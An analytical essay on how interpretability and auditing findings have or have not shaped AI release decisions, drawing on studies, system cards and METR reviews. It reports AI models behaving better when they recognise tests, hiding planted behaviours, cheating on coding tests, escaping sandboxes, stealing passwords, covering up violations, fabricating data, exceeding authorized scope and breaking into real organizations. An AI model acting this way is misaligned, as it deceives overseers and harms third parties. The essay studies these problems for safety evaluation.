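Individual experiments may be unrepresentative, so researchers have also combined their results. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the best-known synthesis, combines 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. Many experiments produced more than one effect size because they tested several conditions or measured several outcomes. The statistical model allows for this overlap, but Guo and colleagues describe the paper as a meta-analysis of 370 studies, which could lead readers to overestimate the evidence.

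Effect sizes here are differences in average performance divided by the standard deviation, which makes different tasks comparable. People with AI help outperformed people alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect. But they did worse, by 0.23, than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

Both results can occur in the same experiment. In one that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, a model identified fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people working alone reached 55%, and people with the model's help reached 69%. The help raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, but they would have done better by always following the model. In a bird identification task, people alone scored 81%, the model 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the model.

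The right comparison depends on whether a person has to make the decision. If the company could let its monitor block requests automatically, highlights are worth having only if staff who use them outperform the monitor. If a law or company policy requires a person to decide, the highlights only need to help that person decide better than they would without them.

Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 synthesis, which compared experiments with and without them. This is weaker evidence against explanations than it sounds, because the experiments also differed in their tasks, models and participants. To measure behavioural value, an experiment has to randomly assign participants to decide with or without the explanation.

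Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that participants were told the right answer after each case in only 10 of them. With explanations but no such feedback, people with AI help did worse, by 0.31, than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. With explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, although this rests on 24 effect sizes and the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48.

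Feedback may help people learn which kinds of explanation accompany a wrong answer. But none of the experiments varied feedback at random, so Berger and colleagues leave this for new experiments to test. The typical experiment had a single session, about 30 cases and no practice, which gave people little chance to learn.

A user study should therefore give participants the feedback they would get at work. A radiologist often learns the result of a biopsy, but an executive who holds back a model may never find out whether it was flawed. If a study told executives the answer after every case, it could make the probe look more useful than it would be in practice.

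The 2026 synthesis, *AutoAnalysis*, covers newer experiments with generative AI. AI agents found, read and coded its 420 papers, which yielded 1,955 effect sizes. People with AI help again did better than people alone, by an effect size of 0.53, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35. The second figure uses only the 171 effect sizes from experiments that also tested the AI by itself.

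This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone. Vaccaro and colleagues call the result exploratory because experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways. They also checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage. A chatbot's explanation is usually a written justification that may not describe what happened inside the model, so the result is only indirect evidence about interpretability findings.

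### Auditing models with planted flaws

An auditor's decision is hard to score because nobody knows for certain what is wrong with a real model. Researchers therefore plant a flaw in a model and ask people or AI agents to find it.

Early tests of this kind used image classifiers. Casper and colleagues planted flaws that made a classifier mislabel any picture with a certain feature, then showed crowdworkers images that interpretability tools had generated from the classifier. With the best tool, crowdworkers picked the right flaw from eight options 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. A competition that ended in 2024 used that score as the record to beat. The score shows that the images carried information about the flaws, but not whether a person could have found the flaws by only testing the classifier on pictures.

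In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, the only one without access to the model's weights and training data, failed. Access to the weights may have helped the successful teams, but they could also search the training data for suspicious documents, which doesn't require interpretability. The experiment can't separate the two advantages.

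In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so they could repeat the audit 16 times for each model and set of tools. They trained 56 versions of a Llama model, each to show one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and to avoid admitting it. The agent questioned a model, then submitted ten guesses, and succeeded if any of them was right.

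| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Letting the model continue plain text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Letting the model write the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answers for it, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Steering the model toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box. Without the helper model, they were no better than ordinary chat, because the agent rarely generated enough varied prompts.

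The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents that described it. On the hardest models, which had learned from demonstrations and had stronger training against confessing, white-box tools lowered the rate by an average of 3.8 percentage points, and no tool of any kind raised it by more than 2.1 points.

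How much internal access appears to help depends on the baseline. In one case, the agent discovered a model's opposition to AI regulation in only 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone. With an SAE it succeeded in 8, because features about regulation and criticism of governments led it to ask about AI policy. The SAE was a great help compared with chat, but the agent did better still with two of the black-box tools, succeeding in 15 attempts with each.

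The agent also failed to use evidence it already had. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Steering toward honesty made the results worse because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent investigated those faults. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that a tool can perform well on its own and still not help the investigator.

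Every model in this experiment had a planted behaviour, so the success rate measures how often agents detected a real problem, but not how often they would raise a false alarm. The experiment would not have penalised an agent for making ten alarming guesses about a sound model. The executive in the release example needs both rates. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) describes a design that includes unflawed models. The auditor, GPT-6 Astra, can only send a model inputs and read its predictions, and the flawed and unflawed versions answer in the same form. The researchers also recorded every query to catch attempts to inspect the testing software instead of the model.

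In Guo and colleagues' smaller audit for toxic training data, the judge saw a text and the model's continuation of it, with or without SAE features. Showing one feature added 0.00 to the judge's accuracy, three added 0.02, and five added 0.04. An ideal reasoner would have got almost all the available value from three features, so the judge missed much of the information in them.

The judge was another language model, Qwen3-14B, so the result is not evidence about human auditors. Only the prompts with features told the judge to act as a security analyst. This wording probably doesn't explain the gain, since the judge also received it with a single feature and did no better than with none. A control that showed the judge random features would settle the question. The judge also couldn't send more prompts to the model it was auditing, as a real auditor without internal access would.

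Flaws that researchers plant in a model may be unusually easy to detect in its internal activity. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested behaviours that nobody had planted. For example, a Gemma model misstated the range of randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters a and b. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, had to predict whether an edit like this would change the behaviour, using either the conversation alone or the conversation plus one of three tools that read the tested model's internal activity, including an SAE.

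None of the tools improved the predictions, and using two other companies' models as predictors gave the same result. Yet the same kinds of tools had helped in audits of planted flaws. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the narrow training used to plant a flaw leaves concepts in the model's internal activity that are unrelated to the conversation, so an auditor can easily spot them. A natural behaviour usually depends on something in the prompt. The tools' output nearly always described both that part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. One tool's output described the connection for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

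The experiment excluded steering and other interventions because changing the model's activity would come close to performing the edit. Its results are therefore evidence only against tools that read internal activity without changing it.

A common defence of such tools is that they suggest hypotheses for other methods to test. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a tool had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. In each case, a language model could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

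### Teaching grandmasters what a chess program knows

Auditors use a finding to judge a model, but people can also use one to improve their own skill and then decide without the model. Schut and colleagues tested this in a 2025 study of AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. They searched AlphaZero's internal activity for directions that represent concepts, and kept those that were absent from human games and that another network could learn from examples.

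Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts. After studying AlphaZero's solutions to such positions, all four did better on new ones.

This is a demanding test, because the players had little left to learn from other people. But the study compares four players with their own earlier scores, so some of the improvement may come from practice with this kind of position. A comparison group could study AlphaZero's solutions to equally hard positions chosen without looking inside the program. If that group improved as much, AlphaZero's moves would be enough without the concepts. The study also measured success on puzzles, and a player might solve more puzzles without winning more games.

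### Why satisfaction, trust and prediction are poor substitutes

Asking people whether they like an explanation takes much less work than scoring thousands of decisions. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, about three-quarters of respondents said that explanation methods had helped them at least moderately. But 44.1% didn't know how to check an explanation's quality. At least a fifth of respondents must therefore have reported being helped without knowing how to check, and their satisfaction can't be evidence that the explanations were right.

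Guo and colleagues cite a 2020 paper in which Buçinca and colleagues compared easier measures with how well people made decisions using an AI system. How much participants trusted or preferred a system did not predict how well they decided with it. Results from tests of whether people could predict the AI's answer also did not predict results from tests with real decisions.

Trusting a model helps people only when the trust is warranted. Suppose staff alone judge 70% of requests correctly and the monitor judges 80% correctly. Staff who trust it completely will improve to 80%. If attackers then change their wording and the monitor's accuracy falls to 60%, staff who still trust it completely will also fall to 60%, which is worse than they would do alone. A questionnaire would show the same high trust both times. The team would learn more by counting how often staff follow the monitor when it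 is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

Predictions of a model's output can be scored as right or wrong, but accurate predictions don't show that people decide better, because a person can predict a mistake without recognizing it as one. After studying the highlights, staff might learn that the probe responds to the word "exploit" and predict its alarms almost perfectly. They still wouldn't know whether a person who asks about an exploit is an attacker or a teacher.

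Prediction is closer to the goal in an audit, where the auditor wants to know what the model will do. But Karvonen and colleagues concede that anyone who can query the model could make the edit and see what happens. They defend their test as a proxy for harder questions that no simple edit can answer, such as whether a model behaved well only because it recognized that it was being tested. A tool that fails on easy questions is unlikely to be reliable on hard ones.

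The result also depends on the predictor's skill. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour, then gave the explanations to other models that had to predict that behaviour. The explanations helped weak predictors, but their confident, specific claims were often wrong and misled strong predictors. An explanation that helps a novice might likewise make an expert's decisions worse.

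## Whether findings have changed decisions to release AI models

A company decides only once whether to release a model, so there is no comparison group that didn't see the finding, as there can be in a user study. Outsiders have to rely on what the company publishes, mainly in its system card, a report on how it tested the model. To judge whether a finding changed the decision, they need to know what the researchers found, who received the finding, what those people could have done, what they did, and whether they would have done the same without it. Companies seldom address the last point directly. Most of the cases here come from Anthropic, which has published internal analyses of a series of Claude models since September 2025.

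### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic tested it in 100 invented scenarios called honeypots, which tempt a model to misbehave. In one, the model works for a company and has been passing the company's techniques to students. It learns it could delete the evidence during a maintenance window without anyone noticing.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), Sonnet 4.5 took a misaligned action (one that goes against its intended goals) in none of the 100 scenarios, compared with about 11% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4. But in over 80% of the scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 also generated text saying it might be in a test. This makes the perfect score hard to interpret, because a model may behave worse when it doesn't detect signs of a test.

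The interpretability team used an SAE to compare the finished model with a version from earlier in its training. The feature whose activity rose most on the honeypot prompts was one the team labelled "fake or suspicious content". The team measured this activity on the prompts alone, so the model's own remarks about a test couldn't have caused the rise.

The team then tried to suppress the recognition by steering. It chose 14 directions in the model's internal activity that seemed related to evaluation awareness. Ten were SAE features, and the other four came from pairs of prompts, such as one introducing a fictional scenario and one introducing a real one. The team subtracted one direction at a time while the model worked through the honeypots.

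Every direction reduced the remarks about tests, and some also made the model take misaligned actions. The highest rate of these actions was 8% to 9%, while most directions gave between 1% and 5% or left the rate at zero. As a control, the team subtracted ten random SAE features at the same strength, which reduced the remarks less and produced no misaligned actions.

The effects were smaller in other tests. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test every time and never misbehaved. Steering produced at most a few misaligned actions, while Sonnet 4's rate was over 40%. In a test about financial crimes, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test only 10% of the time, and steering produced no misaligned actions.

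The experiment doesn't show that 8% is the true rate hidden by the 0%. The figure comes from the most effective of 14 directions, and the team had adjusted the steering strength to get the largest effect without making the model incoherent. Even for that direction, 8 cases in 100 are compatible with a rate from about 4% to 15%.

Steering may also have impaired the model's reasoning. In the scenario with the students, the steered model deleted the files without discussing whether it should, which Anthropic describes as unusual for naturally occurring misbehaviour. The company also cannot rule out that some directions combine awareness of tests with something closer to ethics.

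The team therefore looked for the same connection without steering, in 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features predicted misaligned actions better than chance, but only weakly. Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour is "partially conditioned on evaluation awareness".

### What the result changed

The steering result changed how Anthropic interpreted its tests, though evidence from the model's outputs supported the same interpretation. After early signs that the model recognized tests, the company added a filter that rejected unrealistic auditor messages in its final automated audits. The filter reduced evaluation awareness by about 25% and increased misaligned behaviour by about 5%. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organization that tested the model, also couldn't rule out that evaluation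 awareness partly explained the model's low rate of deception. Neither the filter nor Apollo's doubt depended on white-box access.

Steering tested more directly whether recognizing a test affects the model's behaviour, including when the model doesn't mention it. It also gave a rough idea of the size of the effect, which was more reassuring than alarming because Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved no more often than Sonnet 4 even with its awareness of being tested suppressed. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* likewise concluded that the results do not suggest the model is secretly misaligned. The comparison may make Sonnet 4.5 look better or worse than it should, because Anthropic compared it with an unsteered Sonnet 4, which may also have recognized some of the tests.

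There is no sign that the finding changed the model before its release. Anthropic concluded from the finding that it needed more realistic tests.

The steering results probably didn't change the release either. Anthropic could have delayed Sonnet 4.5, retrained it or offered it to fewer customers. Its account of the decision doesn't mention the steering results and is entirely about capabilities, such as whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model was capable enough to need its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, so it released the model with them.

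Releasing Sonnet 4.5 may have been the right decision. If Anthropic had held it back, its customers would have kept using Sonnet 4, which behaved worse in the same tests.

Evaluation awareness affected what Anthropic published about its next model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic left out the full results of a test suite about blackmail, murder and financial crimes, and explained why in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes. Haiku 4.5 had often said that it was being tested, and Anthropic assumed that it also recognized the tests when it didn't say so. The steering work on Sonnet 4.5 made this assumption more plausible, but Anthropic based its explanation on what the model had said.

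### A change to the training of Claude Opus 4.5

The 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 provides the best evidence that an internal finding changed a model's training. Anthropic removed categories of training material that it suspected of making evaluation awareness worse, and never trained Opus 4.5 on anything resembling a honeypot. It added nothing to discourage awareness directly. Penalizing a model for mentioning tests might only teach it to stop mentioning them.

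This action went beyond interpretability research, but it is unclear whether it depended on the internal finding. Anthropic gives three reasons for the change: Sonnet 4.5 had often mentioned tests, its internal activity showed growing awareness of them, and suppressing that awareness had moderately increased misaligned behaviour. The first reason might have been enough. The other two made it harder to dismiss the model's remarks as harmless, so they probably strengthened the case for changing the training.

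The change worked only in part. An early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned tests less often than Sonnet 4.5, but the rate rose during training and ended at a similar level. The steering results were more favourable. Suppressing the model's awareness of being tested increased misaligned behaviour only slightly, and only in a few settings, so Anthropic inferred that this awareness had less influence on Opus 4.5.

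This inference is fairly weak. The directions and tests differed from those used on Sonnet 4.5, and the controls gave less clear results. In the automated audits, random directions also increased misaligned behaviour, though less than the chosen directions did. In tests of deception and flattery, some of the chosen directions made the model behave better, and random ones sometimes had effects just as large.

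A second finding in the card could also have led to a change in training. In one test, a web search returned invented, damaging stories about Anthropic, and Opus 4.5 answered the user without mentioning them. SAE features suggested that the model interpreted the stories as a prompt injection (text planted to manipulate an AI system), and a feature for "holding back one's true thoughts" was also active. This supported the researchers' suspicion that training the model to ignore prompt injections had also taught it to conceal them.

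The finding gave the training team a specific kind of training to examine, but Anthropic writes only that this kind of training needs more research. A simpler method had also largely supported the finding. The researchers had the model either continue the conversation as the user or write an analysis of it, and the model often identified the stories as a planted test. In 12 of 30 analyses, it also noted that not mentioning them could seem uncooperative or deceptive.

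### Claude Mythos Preview and the routine use of internal monitoring

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organizations in April 2026, is the clearest case of the company withholding a Claude model from general release. The essay *Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* (2026) attributes the limited release to Anthropic's loss of confidence in its own tests, and argues that evidence of evaluation awareness in 29% of cases was enough to prompt the decision.

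Anthropic gave a different reason for restricting Mythos, describing the model as too good at finding unknown security bugs, as Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026) reported. hugobowne's *Overview*, a summary of the system card, also attributes the restriction to the model's cyber capabilities. Doubts about the tests may have made Anthropic more cautious, but its stated reason does not depend on evidence from the model's internals.

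White-box analysis played a smaller part in the case. Earlier versions of Mythos had escaped from restricted test environments, stolen passwords and covered up rule violations. The researchers examined the model's internal activity during such incidents and found active features related to concealment and manipulation. This made an innocent mistake less likely, but the behaviour was serious enough to act on even without this evidence.

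Anthropic also used the model's internal activity to decide which training transcripts its staff should read. According to *Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7*, the company built detectors for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress. It picked out transcripts in which a detector's activity was above the 99th percentile, grouped similar ones and had people review them. In Mythos, this process turned up two cases in which the model tried to remove traces of its actions.

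Anthropic used the same process on Claude Opus 4.7, which it released nine days after announcing Mythos. The monitoring found a few cases of the model cheating on tasks, and a feature for deceptive misrepresentation that became active when the model gave in to a user who was wrong. Anthropic judged that none of this was unusually concerning compared with earlier models.

This changes monitoring, because a signal from inside the model now determines which transcripts people read. It is less clear how much the signal adds, because for Opus 4.5 Anthropic also had another Claude model summarize several hundred thousand training transcripts and rate each summary for concerning behaviour. The best evidence for the internal detectors would be a list of serious cases that they found and the summary review missed, along with what the training team did about them.

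### Claude Opus 4.7

The release of Opus 4.7 is the hardest to reconcile with the view that internal findings influence releases. Anthropic suppressed the model's awareness of tests by steering with the same three directions it used for Mythos. *Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* quotes the system card, in which the company reports a "slightly larger effect" on deception and important omissions than in previous models, and calls the effect "still modest overall".

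The examples are worse than this wording suggests. With its awareness suppressed, the model invented data and claimed to be human. When it found no security flaws in one program, it inserted fake ones. Anthropic called the results "moderately concerning" because the model's honesty might depend partly on circumstances that resemble a test. The essay gives no rates, so readers can't tell whether "slightly larger" means one percentage point or five.

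Anthropic's staff clearly knew about this finding. The company had asked Mythos Preview to compare a nearly final draft of the card's alignment section with internal discussions on Slack. Its published review listed the steering result among the three concerns that had received the most internal attention. The review called the draft fair, though some summary points were milder than the detailed sections. It also noted that Anthropic had prepared the assessment under "real time pressure" and that the researchers wanted more time to explain the results on evaluation awareness.

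The review is unusual evidence of what happened inside Anthropic, though the company chose the reviewer and the material the reviewer saw. The researchers had an open question about Opus 4.7's honesty. Anthropic could have waited until they answered it, but released the model anyway. In its announcement, Anthropic described Opus 4.7 as "largely well-aligned and trustworthy, though not fully ideal in its behavior", and as more honest than Opus 4.6 on some measures.

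A model may be more honest than its predecessor in ordinary tests, while its honesty also depends more on recognizing that it is being tested. A customer who wants to use the model for unsupervised work needs to know both. *Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* advises such customers to trust the model less in settings where it might infer that nobody is observing it. If any have followed this advice by restricting what the model can do unsupervised, the finding has led to action, even though it didn't affect the release.

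### The findings that did stop or delay something

After Opus 4.7, Anthropic also released Claude Opus 4.8, despite reporting "some concerning hints related to evaluation awareness" in the summary of that model's *System Card* (2026). In June, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rated the model's alignment risk as very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reported no new concerning alignment properties.

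When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of what its models had done in recent cybersecurity tests. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations during badly configured tests. Opus 4.7 was one of the models involved, but this doesn't confirm the results of the steering experiment, which measured dishonesty rather than hacking.

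OpenAI's decisions in the same months were also based on its models' behaviour and capabilities. In July 2026, its AI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to improve its security, monitoring and alignment training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's stronger safeguards to the attack and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be capable of extremely damaging cyber-attacks. Here it is fairly easy to say what would have happened without the attack, because the company itself linked the pause to it.

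In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned public release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, meaning that it did things nobody had given it permission to do. OpenAI may also have examined the model's internal activity, but the reported reason concerns only its behaviour. OpenAI had earlier promoted GPT-6 Astra as better at staying within its authorized scope, so it seems to have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for failing the kind of test it had used to defend GPT-6 Astra.

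Two differences between behavioural tests and steering experiments explain the contrast with Opus 4.7. An unsteered model that exceeds its authority in a test may well do the same with customers, but if a steered model lies, researchers first have to show that steering didn't cause the lie by damaging the model. Behavioural failures are also easier to explain to executives.

Interpretability findings also rarely stop a release because they matter most when a model has passed ordinary tests but researchers suspect the results are misleading. If a model behaves badly in those tests, the company can hold it back without examining its internals. To act on an interpretability finding when the model has passed, an executive has to trust a new and disputed method over many good test results, usually with a release date approaching.

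### Whether anyone had said what would stop a release

Both companies had set thresholds in advance, but the thresholds they cite in these decisions concern a model's capabilities. When Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, its policy required a comprehensive assessment of any "notably more capable" model, meaning one with either a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure of capability) or six months of accumulated improvements. In explaining the release, Anthropic did not say what rate of misaligned actions, with or without steering, would have led it to hold the model back.

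Anthropic's policy has since become less definite. According to *Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7*, the version introduced in February 2026 replaced fixed safety levels with an overall judgement of risk. That version also dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate (Semafor, 2026, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

OpenAI had defined a "Critical" level of cyber capability before Astra approached it. Evidence that Astra might reach this level led to stronger safeguards, which is how a threshold should work. OpenAI still released the model after it reached the level, but restricted access to its most powerful cyber abilities.

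OpenAI's public commitment on alignment was much vaguer. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, its chief executive, as saying that OpenAI had always promised to act "if we felt that model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety". Because this condition depends on what the company feels, nobody outside it can use a test result to check whether the condition has been met.

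None of these decisions depended on a promise to stop a release because of a particular internal finding, though a developer may have made one. A company could, for example, commit to holding a model back if suppressing its evaluation awareness made it take misaligned actions more often than the model already on sale ordinarily does, provided that intervening on random directions didn't have the same effect.

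Sonnet 4.5 would have passed, since its rate was 8% to 9%, compared with 11% for Sonnet 4. But an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 would have failed, because steering sometimes pushed its rate above Sonnet 4's. So the rule could have stopped a release if Anthropic had planned to ship that version.

The choice of measure can also change whether a model passes. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic emphasized the final rate of misaligned actions, but for Opus 4.7 it compared how much steering raised that rate. Suppose that steering raises the old model's rate from 8% to 11% and the new model's from 1% to 6%. The new model has the lower final rate but the larger increase, so it passes only on the first measure. A company that picks the measure after seeing the results can nearly always find one that its model passes.

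A company that compares each new model only with the previous one may also accept a series of small declines that add up to a large one. A fixed limit avoids this, but the company has to set it by weighing how bad it would be to release a flawed model against how bad it would be to delay, as in the earlier release example.

### Two readings of a finding that stops nothing

On a favourable reading, Anthropic weighed each finding and rightly judged it too weak to justify a delay. The effects were mostly small, and some may have come from the steering itself. For Sonnet 4.5, trial use inside and outside the company also revealed no surprising difference from the tests. A company interested only in reassurance might not have published an awkward result such as the one for Opus 4.7. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who often criticizes AI companies, wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic was right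 to release that model, but he thought its process for making such decisions was breaking down.

On the unfavourable reading, the findings could never have stopped a release. Words such as "modest" and "moderately concerning" have no agreed meaning, and Anthropic chose them after it had the results. *Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* observes that methods that seemed to signal a crisis in the Mythos report had become routine screening nine days later. If no plausible result would have delayed Opus 4.7, the steering experiment had no value for the decision to release it, whatever it taught the researchers.

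The releases alone don't show whether the findings influenced Anthropic's decisions, because a careful company with weak findings and a company that ignored its findings would both have released all these models. The explanation that Anthropic was careful and the findings were weak is more convincing for Sonnet 4.5, where it published the rates, the controls and the comparison with the model that customers would otherwise have used. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, because Anthropic's own researchers wanted more time to explain the result. Anthropic could make its case much stronger if, before testing its next model, it published the steering result that would make it delay the release.

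## What outside reviewers and regulators can do with a developer's finding

Outsiders have to take a developer's result on trust unless they have enough information and access to check it. The developer chooses the method, runs it and decides what to report, and almost nobody else can look inside the model. A regulator also needs the legal power to act on the result.

### What a reviewer needs before relying on a result

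Suppose a developer assures a regulator that the strong probe from the release example did not flag its new model. If the probe is as good as the developer believes, the chance of a flaw falls from 5% to about 1.2%. Before relying on that figure, the regulator needs

- the method, including what the probe was trained to detect and what score counts as a flag
- the failures as well as the successes, including every version of the probe that the team tried
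- the probe's error rates on models already known to be flawed or sound
- enough access to repeat the test, or to have someone independent repeat it.

Unreported failures can make a clean result much less informative. Suppose the developer trained five versions of the probe, which had the same error rates and made mistakes independently, and reported only one that raised no alarm. If the model is flawed, there is a 67% chance that at least one of the five will miss the flaw. If the model is sound, at least one will almost certainly raise no alarm. The chance of a flaw after such a report is about 3.4%, nearly three times what the regulator would calculate from the reported version alone.

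A regulator may also need stronger evidence than the company does. A regulator who counts harm to the public might put the loss from a flawed model at 1,000 instead of 100. The threshold is then 1.0%, as in the earlier table, and even an honestly reported clean result isn't enough.

### What METR made of Anthropic's interpretability evidence

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments that its models are unlikely to commit sabotage. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated this risk as very low but not negligible for the models the company offered at the time.

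METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with Anthropic's overall risk assessment. METR had read an unredacted draft and an internal critique, and had asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions that METR's assessment depended on. It also asked for more evidence, such as how Anthropic had checked its monitors' accuracy. A draft of the review listed 23 issues and the published version lists 12, partly because Anthropic revised its report in response.

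One remaining complaint was that Anthropic hadn't made clear which evidence was critical, meaning that a different result would have changed the conclusion. Without knowing this, someone who reads an interpretability result in a safety report can't tell whether the conclusion depends on it.

One of the four main claims in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 is that an alignment assessment found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals in the model. The assessment drew on "interpretability investigations", simulated scenarios, monitoring of trial use and external testing. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), METR rated the reasoning and the information behind this claim as sufficient and marked its own view as "Agree".

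In its review, METR mentions interpretability only when repeating Anthropic's claim. METR doesn't say which internal experiments it considered or how much weight it gave them, and none of its recommendations are about them.

METR also agreed only that the assessment found nothing, which is a weak claim. To conclude that there was nothing to find, Anthropic relied on a further claim, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from such an assessment. METR found significant issues with that claim and marked its view as "Uncertain". It expected the model to recognize artificial scenarios, which would make good behaviour in them uninformative. METR and others had also seen misbehaviour that the assessment missed. For example, while measuring the abilities of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and five in which Opus 4.5 did, although it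 had not checked the two models in the same way.

METR therefore recommended that Anthropic investigate how common evaluation awareness was and how it affected behaviour. It didn't propose a method, but steering experiments like those on Sonnet 4.5 are an obvious candidate. METR didn't comment on that kind of evidence, though it might have helped address METR's main objection.

METR also recommended that Anthropic set aside some alignment tests and never use them to guide training. This applies to probes too. If a developer adjusts a model until its deception probe stops raising alarms, the model may have become honest, or it may have become deceptive in a way the probe can't detect. A probe that wasn't used in training could help distinguish the two.

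By asking questions, METR also learned of problems that it couldn't have found in the report. Anthropic privately disclosed methodological faults in its experiments on whether Opus 4.6 could complete a secret side task unnoticed. The faults probably made the model look more capable of this than it was, so METR worried slightly less about the model. But they also made METR slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

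Anthropic could have vetoed the review. According to METR, the company used its editorial rights only to have one minor issue reworded. The review has two versions because Anthropic revised its report after reading the first. METR recommends the first version because it covers the report as METR originally received it.

### Criticizing a case and investigating independently

These reviews mostly examine whether Anthropic's conclusions follow from its evidence. Reviewers can find bad arguments this way, but to find a bad measurement that Anthropic hasn't noticed, they would need separate evidence, which an independent assessment produces.

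METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, using different evidence for each. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. For the section on automated research, METR spent about 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff (Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). This led to a sharper disagreement. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that catastrophic risk was low but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

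This disagreement is about how much AI speeds up research, not what happens inside a model, but it shows what a reviewer can do with data the developer hasn't already selected. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as saying that some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk were redacted, so the public still sees only part of the evidence.

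Anthropic's changing account of its models' break-ins during cybersecurity tests shows why outsiders might want to repeat an internal analysis. In July 2026, the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly wrote in their reasoning that the internet was a simulation. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. It now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that they were reckless.

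Anthropic reached this view mainly by reading the models' actions and written reasoning more closely. It also reran the models with edited transcripts. When the researchers made it clearer that Claude Mythos 5 was on the real internet, the model became more willing to acknowledge possible harm but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. According to Anthropic, its interpretability analyses "weakly suggested" that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state, or more confident than that state warranted.

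Anthropic had also given the earlier interpretation to Congress, according to a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The company's letter blamed the incidents on the misconfigured tests rather than on misaligned goals, a claim it later walked back. Members of Congress who received the letter could not test that claim themselves.

Anthropic has since published the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can check its reading of the model's reasoning, but only someone with access to the model's internal activity can check the interpretability result. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents over an initial eight weeks. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, METR will have broad access, including to transcripts and employees. Neither the article nor Anthropic's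 summary of the agreement mentions internal activity.

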